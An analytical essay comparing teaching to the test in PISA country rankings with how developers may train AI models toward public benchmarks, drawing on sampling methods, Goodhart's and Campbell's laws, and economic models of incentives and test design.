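# Teaching to the Test in PISA Rankings and What It Predicts for Public AI Benchmarks

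## How PISA and public AI benchmarks are built and ranked

The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds in science, reading and mathematics. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member countries, has run it since 2000. After each round, the OECD publishes tables that rank countries by average score. Newspapers report the rankings on their front pages, and some governments have changed curricula and examinations in response to a poor ranking.

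AI developers compete in similar tables. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models by benchmark score or by users' votes. Some critics of leaderboards cite PISA as a precedent. They argue that because countries teach to a test that ranks them, companies will train their models toward the benchmark, and the scores will then overstate what the models can do. Testing that inference requires knowing how each score is produced, because PISA and AI benchmarks differ in who sees the questions beforehand and who runs the test.

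### From sampled schools to a country's score

PISA covers students aged between 15 years and 3 months and 16 years and 2 months who attend school in grade 7 or above. Only a sample of them takes the test, except in very small countries. Cormann (2026), the OECD's secretary-general, likened the method to an opinion poll when he launched the 2025 results on 8 September 2026. More than 760,000 students took the 2025 test, representing about 33 million in 91 countries and "economies" (the OECD's word for participants such as Hong Kong and Macao). The OECD ran PISA every three years until 2025, apart from a one-year delay during the pandemic, and then moved to a four-year cycle.

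PISA samples students in two stages. An international contractor normally draws the schools, and a national centre in each country then draws students within those schools. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Technical Standards* (2025) requires a country to sample at least 150 schools, or all its schools if it has fewer, and to leave out no more than 5% of the target students. England's national report, *PISA 2025* (2026) by the Oxford University Centre for Educational Assessment and UCL Institute of Education, describes a sample that began with 200 secondary schools, each with two similar schools in reserve in case it declined. The plan was for 40 pupils in each participating school to sit the test, and 5,619 pupils from 183 schools took it. Analysts then weight the answers so that a group with too few pupils in the sample still counts in proportion to its size in the country.

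The PISA test lasts two hours, almost all participants take it on computers, and each student sees only some of the questions. One subject receives most of the questions in each round (science in 2025, mathematics in 2022, reading in 2018), and the computer chooses each new block of questions based on how the student did on earlier blocks. A quarter of those who took the science test in 2025 had a fixed version instead. According to the OECD, the test designers divided the science questions for this version into three sets, took sequences of about 11 to 13 questions from each, and gave every student three sequences in a rotated order. Each of these students therefore answered about 33 to 39 science questions, and two students could get different questions or the same ones at different points in the test.

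A school therefore cannot know which questions its students will get, and a student who happened to have practised one of them would gain very little on the rest.

Different questions also mean that a count of right answers cannot serve as the score. Two students with 20 correct answers each may have faced tests of very different difficulty. PISA's analysts instead fit a statistical model that places students and questions on a single scale. In a common form of this model, the probability that a student answers a question correctly is

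P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the student's proficiency, b is the difficulty of the question, and a measures how sharply the question separates stronger students from weaker ones. When θ equals b, the student has an even chance. With thousands of students answering overlapping sets of questions, the analysts can estimate the difficulties and proficiencies together. The OECD fixed the scale for each subject in the first round that gave the subject most of the testing time, setting the average of OECD countries at 500 and the standard deviation at 100. For science that round was 2006. In 2025 the OECD average in science was 482.

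An estimate from about 35 questions is too rough to give to an individual student, and PISA does not report individual scores. Braun and Kirsch (2025), in *Large-Scale Assessments in International Contexts*, describe PISA and its sister surveys as group-score assessments, which report the distribution of scores in a population, whereas an ordinary exam gives each candidate a mark. The stakes (what a participant gains or loses by the score) are therefore lower for students than for governments. Schleicher (2026), the OECD's education director, notes in *PISA 2025*, his summary of the results, that students do not revise for the test and that it does not affect their grades, while ministers scrutinise the results. About two-thirds of the English pupils who sat PISA in spring 2025 took their GCSEs, the national exams at 16, in the same year, and those were the tests they had reason to prepare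 for.

### Secret questions and the rule against training

PISA compares each round with earlier ones using questions that students in both rounds have answered, so most of the questions it carries over return unchanged. Analysts already know how hard these questions were for students in 2022. If students in 2025 do better on them, analysts interpret the change as a rise in proficiency. They also use the old questions to estimate how hard the new ones are.

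That interpretation holds only if nobody has practised the old questions in the meantime. If a question leaked, students would find it easier without being better at science or reading, and the difference would appear in the model's results as learning. So only approved project staff, and students during the test session, may see unpublished questions. The OECD publishes a small number, and schools may use only those.

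The technical standards also restrict how schools prepare students, on the grounds that familiarity with the materials, or training to the test, would "heavily degrade the consistency and validity of the data". Schools may tell participating students how long the test lasts and how missing answers count, and may show them the released questions. They may not hold formal training sessions on the skills or knowledge in PISA questions that are intended to raise scores. The OECD counts practice tests, drills and online modules as formal training. The standard also prohibits combining released questions into a mock PISA paper to prepare students for the real one.

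As worded, however, the standard concerns sessions for students who are about to sit the test and does not mention national curricula or examinations. The OECD publishes a framework for each subject, with definitions of the competencies and sample questions, and a ministry can rewrite its syllabus around that framework years in advance without training any participating students. The ministry may want a higher rank, or it may agree with the OECD about what 15-year-olds should be able to do. The rule does not distinguish between these motives, and lessons could change in the same way under either.

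### Why a rank can move when performance has not

In science, the Chinese regions of Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang, which enter as one participant, came first in 2025 with 597 points. Singapore followed with 560, then Macao with 541, Chinese Taipei with 540 and Japan with 538. The gap between the first two is statistically significant, but the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports no significant difference among Macao, Chinese Taipei and Japan.

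Every average carries a margin of error. Part of it comes from sampling, since another draw of schools would have given a slightly different result. The rest comes from measurement: a student may misread a question or not feel like trying that day. To compare two countries, analysts combine the standard errors of their averages, s₁ and s₂, and call the difference significant at the 95% level if it exceeds

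1.96 × √(s₁² + s₂²)

The United Kingdom ranked 8th with 511 points and the United States 13th with 502, but the nine-point difference is not significant. Finland scored 504, and its smaller difference of seven points from the United Kingdom is significant. The combined standard error must therefore be above roughly 4.6 points in the first comparison and below roughly 3.6 in the second. The British error is the same in both, so the American average must be less precise than the Finnish one. The OECD cannot statistically separate the United States from any of the thirteen other systems ranked 8th to 21st.

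The choice of unit also affects the ranking. The OECD reports the United Kingdom as a whole, but England on its own scored 516, significantly above the United States.

Changes in rank since 2022 are even harder to interpret. The figures below come from the ranking that Schleicher published.

| System | Science score, 2025 | Change in score since 2022 | Rank, 2025 | Change in rank since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
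| United Kingdom | 511 | +12 | 8 | up 7 |
| Finland | 504 | −7 | 12 | down 3 |
| United States | 502 | +2 | 13 | up 3 |
| Belgium | 490 | −1 | 21 | up 3 |
| Lithuania | 488 | +3 | 22 | up 7 |
| Malaysia | 419 | +3 | 62 | down 10 |

Lithuania and Malaysia both gained three points, but one rose seven places and the other fell ten. Belgium lost a point and rose three places. The average across 35 OECD countries fell by three points, which the OECD describes as unchanged. A single country's average is less certain than an average over 35, so Lithuania's three-point gain is weak evidence of a real change. Ranks shift because other systems' scores change, because many systems are within a few points of each other, and because the list itself changes. Schleicher's ranking has 90 entries and omits Cyprus, which appears in the OECD's full table with 411 points. Including Cyprus would move Azerbaijan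 and every system below it down one place. For such reasons, the Oxford University Centre for Educational Assessment and UCL Institute of Education advise caution with the rank order and base their own comparisons on statistically significant differences.

A margin of error accounts for chance but does not correct for a biased sample. An outside group reviews each country's data before publication and recommends how the OECD should treat any faults. According to the OECD's *Important note regarding countries participating in PISA 2025*, six countries received an asterisk for missing at least one sampling standard: Albania, Canada, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and the United States. Chalkbeat (2026), an American education news site, reported the OECD's warning that too many school responses in the United States were incomplete to rule out bias or to determine the direction of any bias.

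As a rule of thumb, the OECD says that students of about 15 gain roughly 20 points in a year of schooling. This figure is an average based on comparing students at different points in their schooling in a limited number of countries, and the countries differ considerably. In science, the estimate is 24.5 points for England, 16.6 for Cambodia and 13.8 for the United States. The OECD tells readers not to use a single figure to convert any difference into years of schooling, but Cormann did roughly that at the launch. He put the 85-point gap between students from rich and poor families at about four years of learning, and Cambodia's 35-point gain since 2022 at "well over a year". At Cambodia's own estimated pace, 35 points is about two years. The 20-point rule is useful for seeing that a three-point change is small, but not for much more precise comparisons.

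### How a benchmark ranks AI models

*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as one or more datasets paired with an evaluation metric, which a research community adopts as a common way to compare methods. University groups build many benchmarks, and companies and non-profits build others. No governing board like PISA's oversees them. A benchmark becomes important because developers report their scores on it and other people look for those scores.

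To make an AI benchmark, a team first chooses an ability to test, such as school mathematics or repairing software. It then collects tasks and decides what counts as success. A multiple-choice answer must match the answer key, code may have to pass a set of automatic checks, and a human or another AI model may judge an essay. Whoever runs the models on the tasks also chooses the wording of the instructions, the tools a model may use and the number of attempts it gets, all of which can change the result. The score is usually the percentage of tasks solved.

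Some leaderboards use votes instead. On Chatbot Arena, visitors type a request, read two anonymous answers and pick the better one. The site rates models with a system like the one used in chess. If model A has rating R_A and model B has R_B, the chance that A wins a vote is predicted to be 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), so a model with a 100-point lead is expected to win 64% of votes. PISA's analysts use the same S-shaped curve, with a test question in place of the rival model.

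Benchmark scores also have margins of error. If a model solves a proportion p of n tasks, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). A score of 80% on 500 tasks therefore has a 95% margin of error of about ±3.5 percentage points. Two models usually answer the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison can detect a smaller difference than this margin suggests. Even so, a one-point lead on a benchmark of this size may be no more meaningful than Macao's lead over Chinese Taipei in PISA.

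The choice of tasks can also change the ranking. Wohnig and colleagues illustrate this with two models that each solve half of all tasks of some kind. If a test includes only tasks that the first model solves and the second fails, the first scores 100% and the second zero, although they are equally able. Wohnig and colleagues raise a milder version of this problem with Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Its organisers kept only questions that a particular group of models had failed, which puts those models at a disadvantage to any model outside the group.

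A model's benchmark score is usually reported by either its developer or a leaderboard operator. A developer that publishes its own scores when it releases a model also decides which benchmarks to mention. A leaderboard operator may run the models under its own conditions, which gives the developer less control. In PISA, a government cannot mark its own students' papers by its own rules, because all countries follow common coding guides and an outside group reviews the data. Wohnig and colleagues stress that AI evaluations, unlike supervised human examinations, lack proctors, identity checks and appeals. They add that a team may train on test questions, submit as often as it likes, or report only its good results, often without breaking any current norm. They are arguing for PeerBench, an evaluation platform they designed, so they have a reason to emphasize these faults. Their paper shows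 that developers have the opportunity to do these things, but not how often they do them.

The biggest difference in design is that many well-known benchmarks have a public test set. Anyone can download the questions and answers for MMLU, a multiple-choice test across dozens of academic and professional subjects, or GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This lets outsiders check the questions for errors and repeat a developer's result. But developers train their models on enormous quantities of text from the internet, and public questions can end up in that text without anyone intending it. This is usually called contamination. PISA would face the same problem if the OECD put its whole question bank and marking guide online and left them there between rounds.

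A hidden test set avoids this by keeping the questions from the public and from developers. Scale AI runs leaderboards this way. Hidden questions are harder to train on, but outsiders have to trust the curator, who alone knows what the questions are and whether they are any good. Secrecy is also limited when a model runs only on its developer's computers, because the curator has to send the questions there to test it.

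LiveBench takes a third approach and renews its questions every month, which limits the time anyone has to train on them. It publishes the old questions after use. However, a new set of questions may be harder or easier than the last. PISA handles this problem by repeating secret questions from one round to the next, but a benchmark that publishes all its old questions cannot do the same.

### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and the claim to be tested

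Most of the theory behind the worry about rankings comes from two sayings from the 1970s. One is Goodhart's law, which Charles Goodhart, an economist then advising the Bank of England, formulated in 1975 while writing about British monetary policy. The authorities had found seemingly stable statistical relationships involving the money supply, but these broke down once policy relied on them. Goodhart wrote that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about the auditing of British universities.

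Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, came to a similar view through evaluating public programmes. In a 1976 paper he argued that the more a quantitative social indicator is used to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. One of his examples was schools, where he thought achievement tests could be good indicators while teachers aimed at general competence, but lost this value once teachers aimed at the scores. He cited an experiment in Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, in which private contractors were paid by test results to teach struggling pupils. The contractors turned out to be teaching the answers to questions on the final test.

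Campbell's law, unlike Goodhart's, predicts harm to the teaching as well as to the score. Neither law predicts how large the effect will be, how much pressure is needed to produce it, or whether careful test design can prevent it. The Texarkana contractors knew the questions and were paid according to students' scores, whereas a mathematics teacher in Finland doesn't know the PISA questions and isn't paid by the score.

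The construct is the ability that a test is meant to measure. Teaching to the test means teaching what the test is expected to contain, which may or may not improve the construct. Score inflation is the part of a score gain that does not reflect a gain in the construct. Suppose a country's PISA score rises by 20 points, and a second test of the same ability, which nobody has prepared for, shows a gain equivalent to 12 points. The other eight points are a rough estimate of the inflation, subject to the errors in both tests.

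The argument from PISA to AI benchmarks needs three premises, and each could be false while the others hold.

1. A published ranking creates an incentive to score well. This would fail if those who decide how to prepare, whether in a ministry or an AI company, gain little from a higher place.
2. The incentive changes preparation. This would fail if governments complain about their rank and leave lessons as they were, or if developers train their models as they would have done without the leaderboard.
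3. The changed preparation makes the score a worse guide to the construct. This would fail if the preparation improves the ability itself, so that students or models do as well on questions nobody prepared them for as their scores would lead one to expect.

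## What theory says about teaching to a test

A ranking may lead a school to teach more, to teach different things, or to cheat. Each can raise the score, whether or not students improve at what the test is meant to measure. Goodhart's law does not distinguish between these responses. Education researchers have sorted them by their effect on the score, and economists have modelled when a teacher or a company would choose one over another.

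### Kinds of test preparation

The seven-category classification used here comes from *Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001).

| Preparation | Example | Does the construct improve? |
|---|---|---|
| More teaching | An extra hour of mathematics a week | Usually, up to a point |
| Harder work | Teachers mark more homework | Usually, up to a point |
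| Better teaching | A clearer way of explaining fractions | Usually |
| Reallocation | Less geometry and more algebra, because the test is mostly algebra | Depends on what loses time |
| Alignment | A syllabus rewritten to match the content of the test | Depends on what the new syllabus drops |
| Coaching | Practice in eliminating wrong answers to multiple-choice questions | Rarely |
| Cheating | Giving students the answers | No |

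Daniel Koretz, an education researcher at Harvard, returned to the list in a later paper, *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (2015), and treated alignment as a form of reallocation. To separate reallocation from coaching, he described a test as a bundle of elements, such as solving an equation or reading a graph. Each element has a test weight, which is how much the score depends on it, and an inference weight, which is how much it matters to the conclusion people draw from the score. Many elements that matter have a test weight of zero because a test has room for few questions. Other elements, such as the multiple-choice format, affect the score but do not matter to the conclusion.

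In reallocation, a teacher moves time to the parts of a subject that count heavily toward the test score. Students do get better at those parts, and the score accurately reflects this. But readers overestimate how well the students know the whole subject, because they assume the students are just as good at what the test left out.

Coaching can make a score misleading even about the material the test covers. Koretz cites a Massachusetts test-preparation book that suggested memorising common right triangles with whole-number sides, such as 3:4:5, for questions on Pythagoras's theorem. A student could answer those questions without understanding the theorem.

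Reallocation and coaching can sometimes help students. Students are better off if a school moves time to the more important parts of a subject, and practice with a very unusual test format can help them show what they already know. Taking time from another subject does not inflate the score. If a school cuts music to teach more mathematics, its mathematics score still accurately reflects what students know in mathematics, even if they learn less music.

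*Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* (Koretz, 2005) argues that aligning a test with the curriculum is not enough to prevent score inflation, even though students then study what they are meant to learn. Koretz told Education Week (2008) that even a test that is "right on target" will produce inflated scores if schools neglect other material that matters to the conclusion drawn from those scores. If a ministry rewrites its syllabus around the PISA framework, whether its students gain therefore depends on what the new syllabus leaves out that the old one covered.

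Teaching to a test requires the test to be somewhat predictable. Koretz found many patterns in New York's mathematics tests. In the first four years of one programme, the eighth-grade test had six questions on an algebra standard about angles and parallel lines, and none on a standard about representing numerical information in different ways. A teacher who noticed had a reason to drop the second topic. In the seventh-grade test, four of the five questions on scientific notation required students to pick the largest of four numbers written with powers of ten. Students could learn to pick the one with the largest exponent, and to break a tie by the number in front, without knowing what an exponent is.

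Teachers must also notice such patterns and be able to use them. Because PISA keeps test questions secret, a country has more scope to align its teaching with the test and practise the format than to drill answers. If a benchmark's test set is public, developers don't need to predict the questions because they can already see them.

### One hundred topics and one hundred hours

Suppose a subject has 100 topics and a teacher has 100 hours. Each hour on a topic adds 50 percentage points of mastery, up to 100%. If the teacher spends an hour on each topic, students master 50% of each topic and score 50% on any fair test.

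Now suppose the test always covers the same 30 topics. The teacher moves 21 hours from the 70 untested topics to the tested ones. Each tested topic then gets 51/30 = 1.7 hours, and each untested topic gets 49/70 = 0.7 hours.

| | Even teaching | After moving 21 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Mastery of the 30 tested topics (the score) | 50% | 85% |
| Mastery of the 70 untested topics | 50% | 35% |
| Average mastery of all 100 topics | 50% | 50% |

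The score rises by 35 points, but average mastery stays at (30 × 85 + 70 × 35)/100 = 50. Nobody has cheated, and the students know more about the 30 topics. If students learned less from a second hour on a topic than from the first, as often happens, average mastery would fall.

If the examiners pick 30 of the 100 topics at random after the teaching is over, the teacher gains nothing on average by moving the hours, because the expected score is 50% either way. Moving them only adds risk, since the score would then vary from draw to draw with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, while teaching all topics equally would give 50% every time.

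Keeping the questions secret would not be enough. If everyone knows which 30 topics the test covers, students will still score 85% on new questions about those topics. Similarly, a hidden test set for an AI benchmark prevents a developer from training on the answers, but not from concentrating on the kind of task it contains.

So far every topic has counted equally. Suppose instead that the tested topics carry a share s of the subject's total importance. After the move, mastery weighted by importance is

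85s + 35(1 − s) = 35 + 50s

Weighted mastery exceeds 50% whenever s, the weight given to the tested topics, is above 0.3, their share of the list. If s is 0.6, weighted mastery rises to 65%, a real improvement of 15 points. The score rises by 35 points, so the other 20 are inflation. If the untested topics don't matter, s is 1 and the whole gain is real. People looking at the same figures can therefore disagree about whether a country has improved, because they have different views of what 15-year-olds should know.

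In practice nobody can observe average mastery, so researchers compare the test with an audit test of the same construct that nobody has prepared for. The two tests usually have different scales, so each gain has to be in standard deviations:

score inflation = (gain on the test ÷ standard deviation of the test) − (gain on the audit test ÷ standard deviation of the audit test)

In the earlier example, a country gains 20 points in PISA. If it also gains 6 points on an audit test with a standard deviation of 50, the estimated inflation is 20/100 − 6/50 = 0.08 standard deviations, or about eight PISA points.

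The estimate depends on the choice of audit test. In the example with 100 topics, an audit test on the same 30 topics would show the full gain, so the inflation would be missed. An audit test can also suggest inflation where there is none, because two tests can diverge even when nobody is preparing for either. Koretz notes that in the 1970s, when the stakes were low, the scores of Iowa's eighth-graders fell nearly twice as fast on one test as the same students' scores did on another a year later. A small gap may therefore reflect a difference in content. Koretz treats a large gap between tests with similar purposes as a sign that inflation is likely, and he reports that studies of American state tests have often found such gaps.

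### Rewarding one task among several

The teacher in the example moved all the hours she could spare. Whether a real teacher would do the same depends on what she gains and how she would otherwise use the time. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) built the model that economists usually start from, in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they could measure some of the work and pay for it.

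In the model, an employer (the principal) hires a worker (the agent) who divides effort among several tasks. The employer cannot see the effort and has only measures of the results, with random error in each measure. The worker receives a base wage plus a bonus proportional to each measure. The worker dislikes risk and finds each additional unit of effort harder than the last.

One of the paper's cases is a teacher who can spend effort on basic skills, which a test measures, or on higher-order thinking, which no test measures. The best bonus per unit of measured basic skills is then

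α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly the cost of extra effort on each task rises as the teacher puts more effort into that task. C₁₂ measures how much effort on one task raises the cost of extra effort on the other. The teacher's dislike of risk is r, and the variance of the error in the test is σ². A noisier test makes the denominator larger and the bonus smaller, because the teacher needs extra pay to accept a riskier bonus.

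The numerator describes the tradeoff in teaching to the test. B₁ is what the employer gains when the teacher works harder on basic skills, and B₂C₁₂/C₂₂ is what the employer loses when the teacher takes that effort away from teaching thinking skills. If B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ all equal 1 and the test has no error, the best bonus depends only on C₁₂. The bonus is 1 when the tasks do not affect each other (C₁₂ = 0). It falls to 0.4 when they compete for the teacher's effort and C₁₂ is 0.6, and rises to 1.5 when work on one makes the other easier and C₁₂ is −0.5.

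Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a more extreme result, which they illustrate with a builder who renovates houses. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not whether he is careful, and the job is worthless without care. The builder willingly does a certain amount of work without a bonus, and does not mind how he divides it between speed and care. Any bonus for finishing on time then moves all his effort to speed, so the owner does best to pay a fixed price, even if the builder does not mind risk. This result depends on the builder's willingness to work without a bonus, since otherwise he would do nothing for a fixed price.

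Some evidence for the model comes from New York City, which began to give more weight in tenure decisions to teachers' value-added, an estimate of how much each teacher raises students' test scores. The economists Dinerstein and Opper found that teachers raised their value-added and produced less of what did not count towards tenure.

The model gives no reason to expect teachers to change their lessons for PISA on their own if they get no bonus for the results. The pressure would have to come through a minister who gains politically from a better rank and can change the curriculum. An AI company both gains from a higher score and decides how to train its AI model. How much this distorts its work depends largely on C₁₂, which represents whether training for the benchmark takes effort from other abilities or makes them easier to improve.

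### When it pays to announce the questions

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, the economist Edward Lazear (2006) argues that it is sometimes better not to keep a test's questions secret. He compares examiners to police officers trying to stop drivers from speeding. If there are few officers and nobody knows where they are, drivers may risk speeding everywhere. If the police announce their positions, drivers slow down there at least. With many officers, secrecy is better, because the risk of a fine is high on every road.

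An earlier version, Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, sets out the algebra. A subject has n items of knowledge, and the exam asks about m of them. Learning an item costs the student V, and failing a question costs K, for example in a worse chance of a college place. If the questions are secret, each item has a probability m/n of appearing, so the student learns everything when V is below (m/n)K and nothing when it is above. If the examiners announce the questions, the student learns those m items whenever V is below K. Announcing them therefore produces more learning when

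(m/n)K < V < K

If a test draws 10 questions at random from 100 items, and the penalty for not knowing a tested item is 50, then the expected penalty for skipping an item is 5 when the questions are secret. A student who needs 4 units of effort to learn an item, measured on the same scale as the penalty, will learn all 100 items for a secret test but only the 10 tested items if they are announced. A student who needs 20 units per item will learn the 10 announced items but would learn none for a secret test.

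Lazear then lets the cost vary between items and students, from 0 to 1, with a penalty of 0.5. If most costs are near the top of the range, students learn an average of 2.5 items from an announced test and 0.25 from a secret one. If most are near the bottom, they learn 7.5 from the announced test and 9.75 from the secret one. He concludes that young children should be told which words will be on a spelling test, while graduate students should know only the general area of their exam. The same algebra applies to teachers if V is the cost of teaching an item. Teachers who enjoy their work need less incentive, so a broad, secret test suits them better.

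Lazear assumes that learning one item does not make another easier or harder to learn, and that every announced item is worth knowing. The second assumption is reasonable for ten spelling words, but not for ten questions whose answers a student can memorise. An AI model that has memorised the answers in a public test set has learned only about those questions. Lazear's argument therefore supports publishing what a benchmark covers more than publishing its questions. Even then, it applies only if a developer would otherwise not work on the tested ability at all.

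### Tests that never repeat a question

PISA repeats some questions so that its rounds can be compared, and it keeps those questions secret. Many school tests need a similar overlap in questions or format from year to year, and teachers who see past tests can learn from the overlap what to expect.

Barlevy and Neal (2012), in *Pay for Percentile*, propose a bonus scheme for teachers that does without the overlap. Their working paper, Barlevy and Neal (2011), in *Pay for Percentile*, contains a short model of why coaching happens. An hour of ordinary teaching adds one unit of skill, and the score rises to match. An hour of coaching adds only θ units of skill, where θ is less than 1, but raises the score by as much as θ + μ units of skill would. The extra μ comes from familiarity with the test. A teacher whose pay depends on the score will coach if

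θ + μ > 1

Suppose θ is 0.3 and μ is 0.8. An hour of coaching then raises the score by 1.1, while an hour of ordinary teaching raises it by 1, so the teacher coaches, and students learn less than a third of what they could have. If the examiners write a new test and μ falls to 0.5, an hour of coaching raises the score by only 0.8, and the teacher returns to ordinary teaching. Barlevy and Neal think it reasonable that μ grows with the share of questions that examiners repeat, but they do not estimate by how much.

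A test with nothing in common with last year's can still rank students, though it cannot show whether they have improved since then. In Barlevy and Neal's scheme, officials give each student a percentile rank among students who began the year at the same level in similar classes. They then pay each teacher a bonus proportional to the sum of the ranks of that teacher's students. In effect, each teacher enters a series of contests against teachers with similar students.

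The prize for each contest has to be R/h(0), where R is the social value of one more unit of learning and h(0) is the amount by which one more unit raises the chance of winning when both teachers work equally hard. The expected reward for that unit is then h(0) × R/h(0) = R, which is what the learning is worth. Barlevy and Neal prove that both teachers then choose the socially best effort, provided that luck plays a large enough part in the results. With too little luck, the prize becomes so small that a teacher may do better by working less and losing.

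The proof assumes that officials can match teachers of similar ability, or that teachers do not know how they compare with their rivals. It covers only skills that a test can rank, and the scheme does nothing to prevent cheating. *Pay by Design* (Loyalka, Sylvia and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial in 216 schools in western China, in which teachers under this scheme outperformed those paid by class averages or by average gains. This supports paying by rank, but the trial did not test whether new questions stop coaching.

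To track long-term trends, Barlevy and Neal recommend a separate test with repeated questions and no stakes for teachers, given to only a random sample of schools. Neal (2011), in *The Design of Performance Pay in Education*, likewise recommends varying the content and format of any test that affects pay and using another test to measure achievement. PISA is close to this separate test, except that its ranking gives governments a stake in the results.

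AI benchmarks that replace their questions follow the first half of the advice. Their teams can also recover some of the lost comparison over time by running old models on the new questions, as long as those models are still available. A school cannot do the same with last year's students, because they have changed since they took the test.

### A model of benchmarks and AI developers

*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI. The employer becomes a benchmark designer, the worker becomes a lab, and the bonus becomes the weight each question has in the published score. Most benchmarks weight every question equally. Haupt and colleagues ask which weights would do the most good, given that the lab will respond to them.

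The lab chooses how much to spend on different kinds of training. These include pretraining (general training on very large amounts of text), supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct answers). A matrix A gives the effect of each kind of training on each question, C gives the costs, and v is the list of weights. The lab's best choice of effort is

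a = C⁻¹Aᵀv

It puts more effort into a kind of training if that training is cheap and raises performance on questions with large weights. If society values the questions according to weights w, the noise in the results is Σ, and the lab's dislike of risk is r, the designer's best weights are

v = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw, where M = AC⁻¹Aᵀ

M measures how much the lab will improve on each question in response to the weights. For a single question with improvability x and noise s, the formula reduces to v = w·x/(x + rs). If a question is worth 1 and rs is 1, its best weight is 0.8 when x is 4 and 0.5 when x is 1. A designer should therefore give less weight to a valuable question if labs can hardly improve on it or if its results depend heavily on luck.

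In the example with 100 topics, every hour spent on one topic was taken from another. But a lab can also spend more in total, and the same training can improve many abilities. Suppose a benchmark includes question 1 but not question 2. Each unit of general training raises performance on both questions by one unit, while each unit of drilling raises it by one unit on question 1 only. If *a* units of either kind of training cost ½*a*², and the lab values each unit of improvement on question 1 at 1, it does one unit of each. Performance then rises by two units on question 1 and one unit on question 2. The score overstates the average improvement of 1.5 units, but the untested ability also improves.

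To test part of this theory on real training, Haupt and colleagues compared the costs of pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They used a family of small, four-billion-parameter models whose developers had varied the amount of each, and tested them on questions from MMLU and other standard benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning was the cheapest way to improve on 50.3% of the questions, reinforcement learning on 35.4% and pretraining on 14.3%. The median cost of improvement was about 29 times as high on questions where pretraining was cheapest as on those where fine-tuning was. Haupt and colleagues conclude that weighting questions equally would steer labs towards those they can improve on by fine-tuning.

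This is at most suggestive evidence about the largest developers, because the models were several orders of magnitude smaller than the leading ones and all the fine-tuning examples were mathematical. The costs show what a lab could do cheaply, but they aren't evidence that any lab did it.

An extension of the model adds a second lab and gives a larger prize to the one that ranks first. If the gap between the prizes doubles, each lab doubles its effort on every kind of training, but the proportions stay the same for any given set of weights. In this version, a more competitive leaderboard makes labs work harder at whatever the benchmark already rewards. As in Barlevy and Neal's contests, the result holds only if luck affects the scores enough.

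Haupt and colleagues don't model how a lab chooses which scores to disclose, leaving that for later work. They also define social value in terms of performance on the questions themselves, so a memorised answer counts as much as one the AI worked out. Their formula therefore covers reallocation but not coaching or contamination. To cover those, it would need a term like Barlevy and Neal's μ, the part of a score that comes from knowing the test.

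## Policy records: what governments changed because of PISA

Policy records show how much pressure ministers have felt from PISA rankings and how they responded. Some set a target for their country's rank or score, but a target alone does not change lessons. Others rewrote a curriculum or an exam to require the kind of reasoning PISA tests, which can change lessons for every student. A few had students practise PISA-type questions, which is closer to coaching.

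### How much governments care about their rank

The most detailed evidence on who feels responsible for PISA results dates from 2008. The OECD's *External Evaluation of the Policy Impact of PISA*, by David Hopkins, Dianne Pennock and Jo Ritzen, drew on questionnaires from 659 people in 43 countries and economies. The respondents included 145 policymakers, 125 academics, 79 school principals, 72 local officials and 65 parents, as well as journalists, business people and teachers' representatives. Seventy per cent said that international comparisons and rankings were an extremely or very important part of the results in their country.

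Far fewer felt responsible for those results. Only 24% of the policymakers said their own group felt responsible to a great or very great extent, compared with 2% of principals and teachers' representatives and no parents. The officials who run PISA in each country organised the questionnaires, so the respondents may well have been more interested in PISA than their colleagues.

Ministers can still suffer politically for poor PISA results even if they don't feel responsible for them. Montserrat Gomendio, who ran Spanish education policy as secretary of state before working at the OECD, writes in *PISA* (Education Next, 2023) that politicians treat PISA as a high-stakes exam because poor results bring bad press and blame. She cites the OECD's account of Germany, where the first results caused such an uproar that politicians who ignored it risked their careers.

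Public interest has fallen since then in many countries. John Jerrim, an education researcher at University College London, counted Google searches for PISA in *Has Peak PISA passed?* (2023). In his summary for FFT Education Datalab, he reports that British searches peaked in December 2013, when the OECD published the 2012 results, and reached only about 40% of that peak in December 2019, when the 2018 results came out. PISA still received about ten times as many searches worldwide as its main rival, the Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study (TIMSS), when the two published their 2015 results a week apart.

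Jerrim told EducationHQ, an education news site, that search interest in PISA had fallen in Japan and Germany over the previous decade but risen in Sweden and Türkiye. If searches are a fair guide, the incentive to climb the ranking has weakened in two of the countries that reacted most strongly to early results. But searches measure curiosity, not what a minister stands to lose from a poor ranking. Google also reports them as a share of all searches, and the 2019 results came out nine days before a British general election, so election searches may have reduced PISA's share in Britain.

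### Targets for a rank or a score

The OECD encourages governments to compare themselves with more successful systems. In its summary of the 2012 results, it wrote that policymakers could use them to "set policy targets against measurable goals achieved by other education systems". Several governments went further and set targets for their own PISA results.

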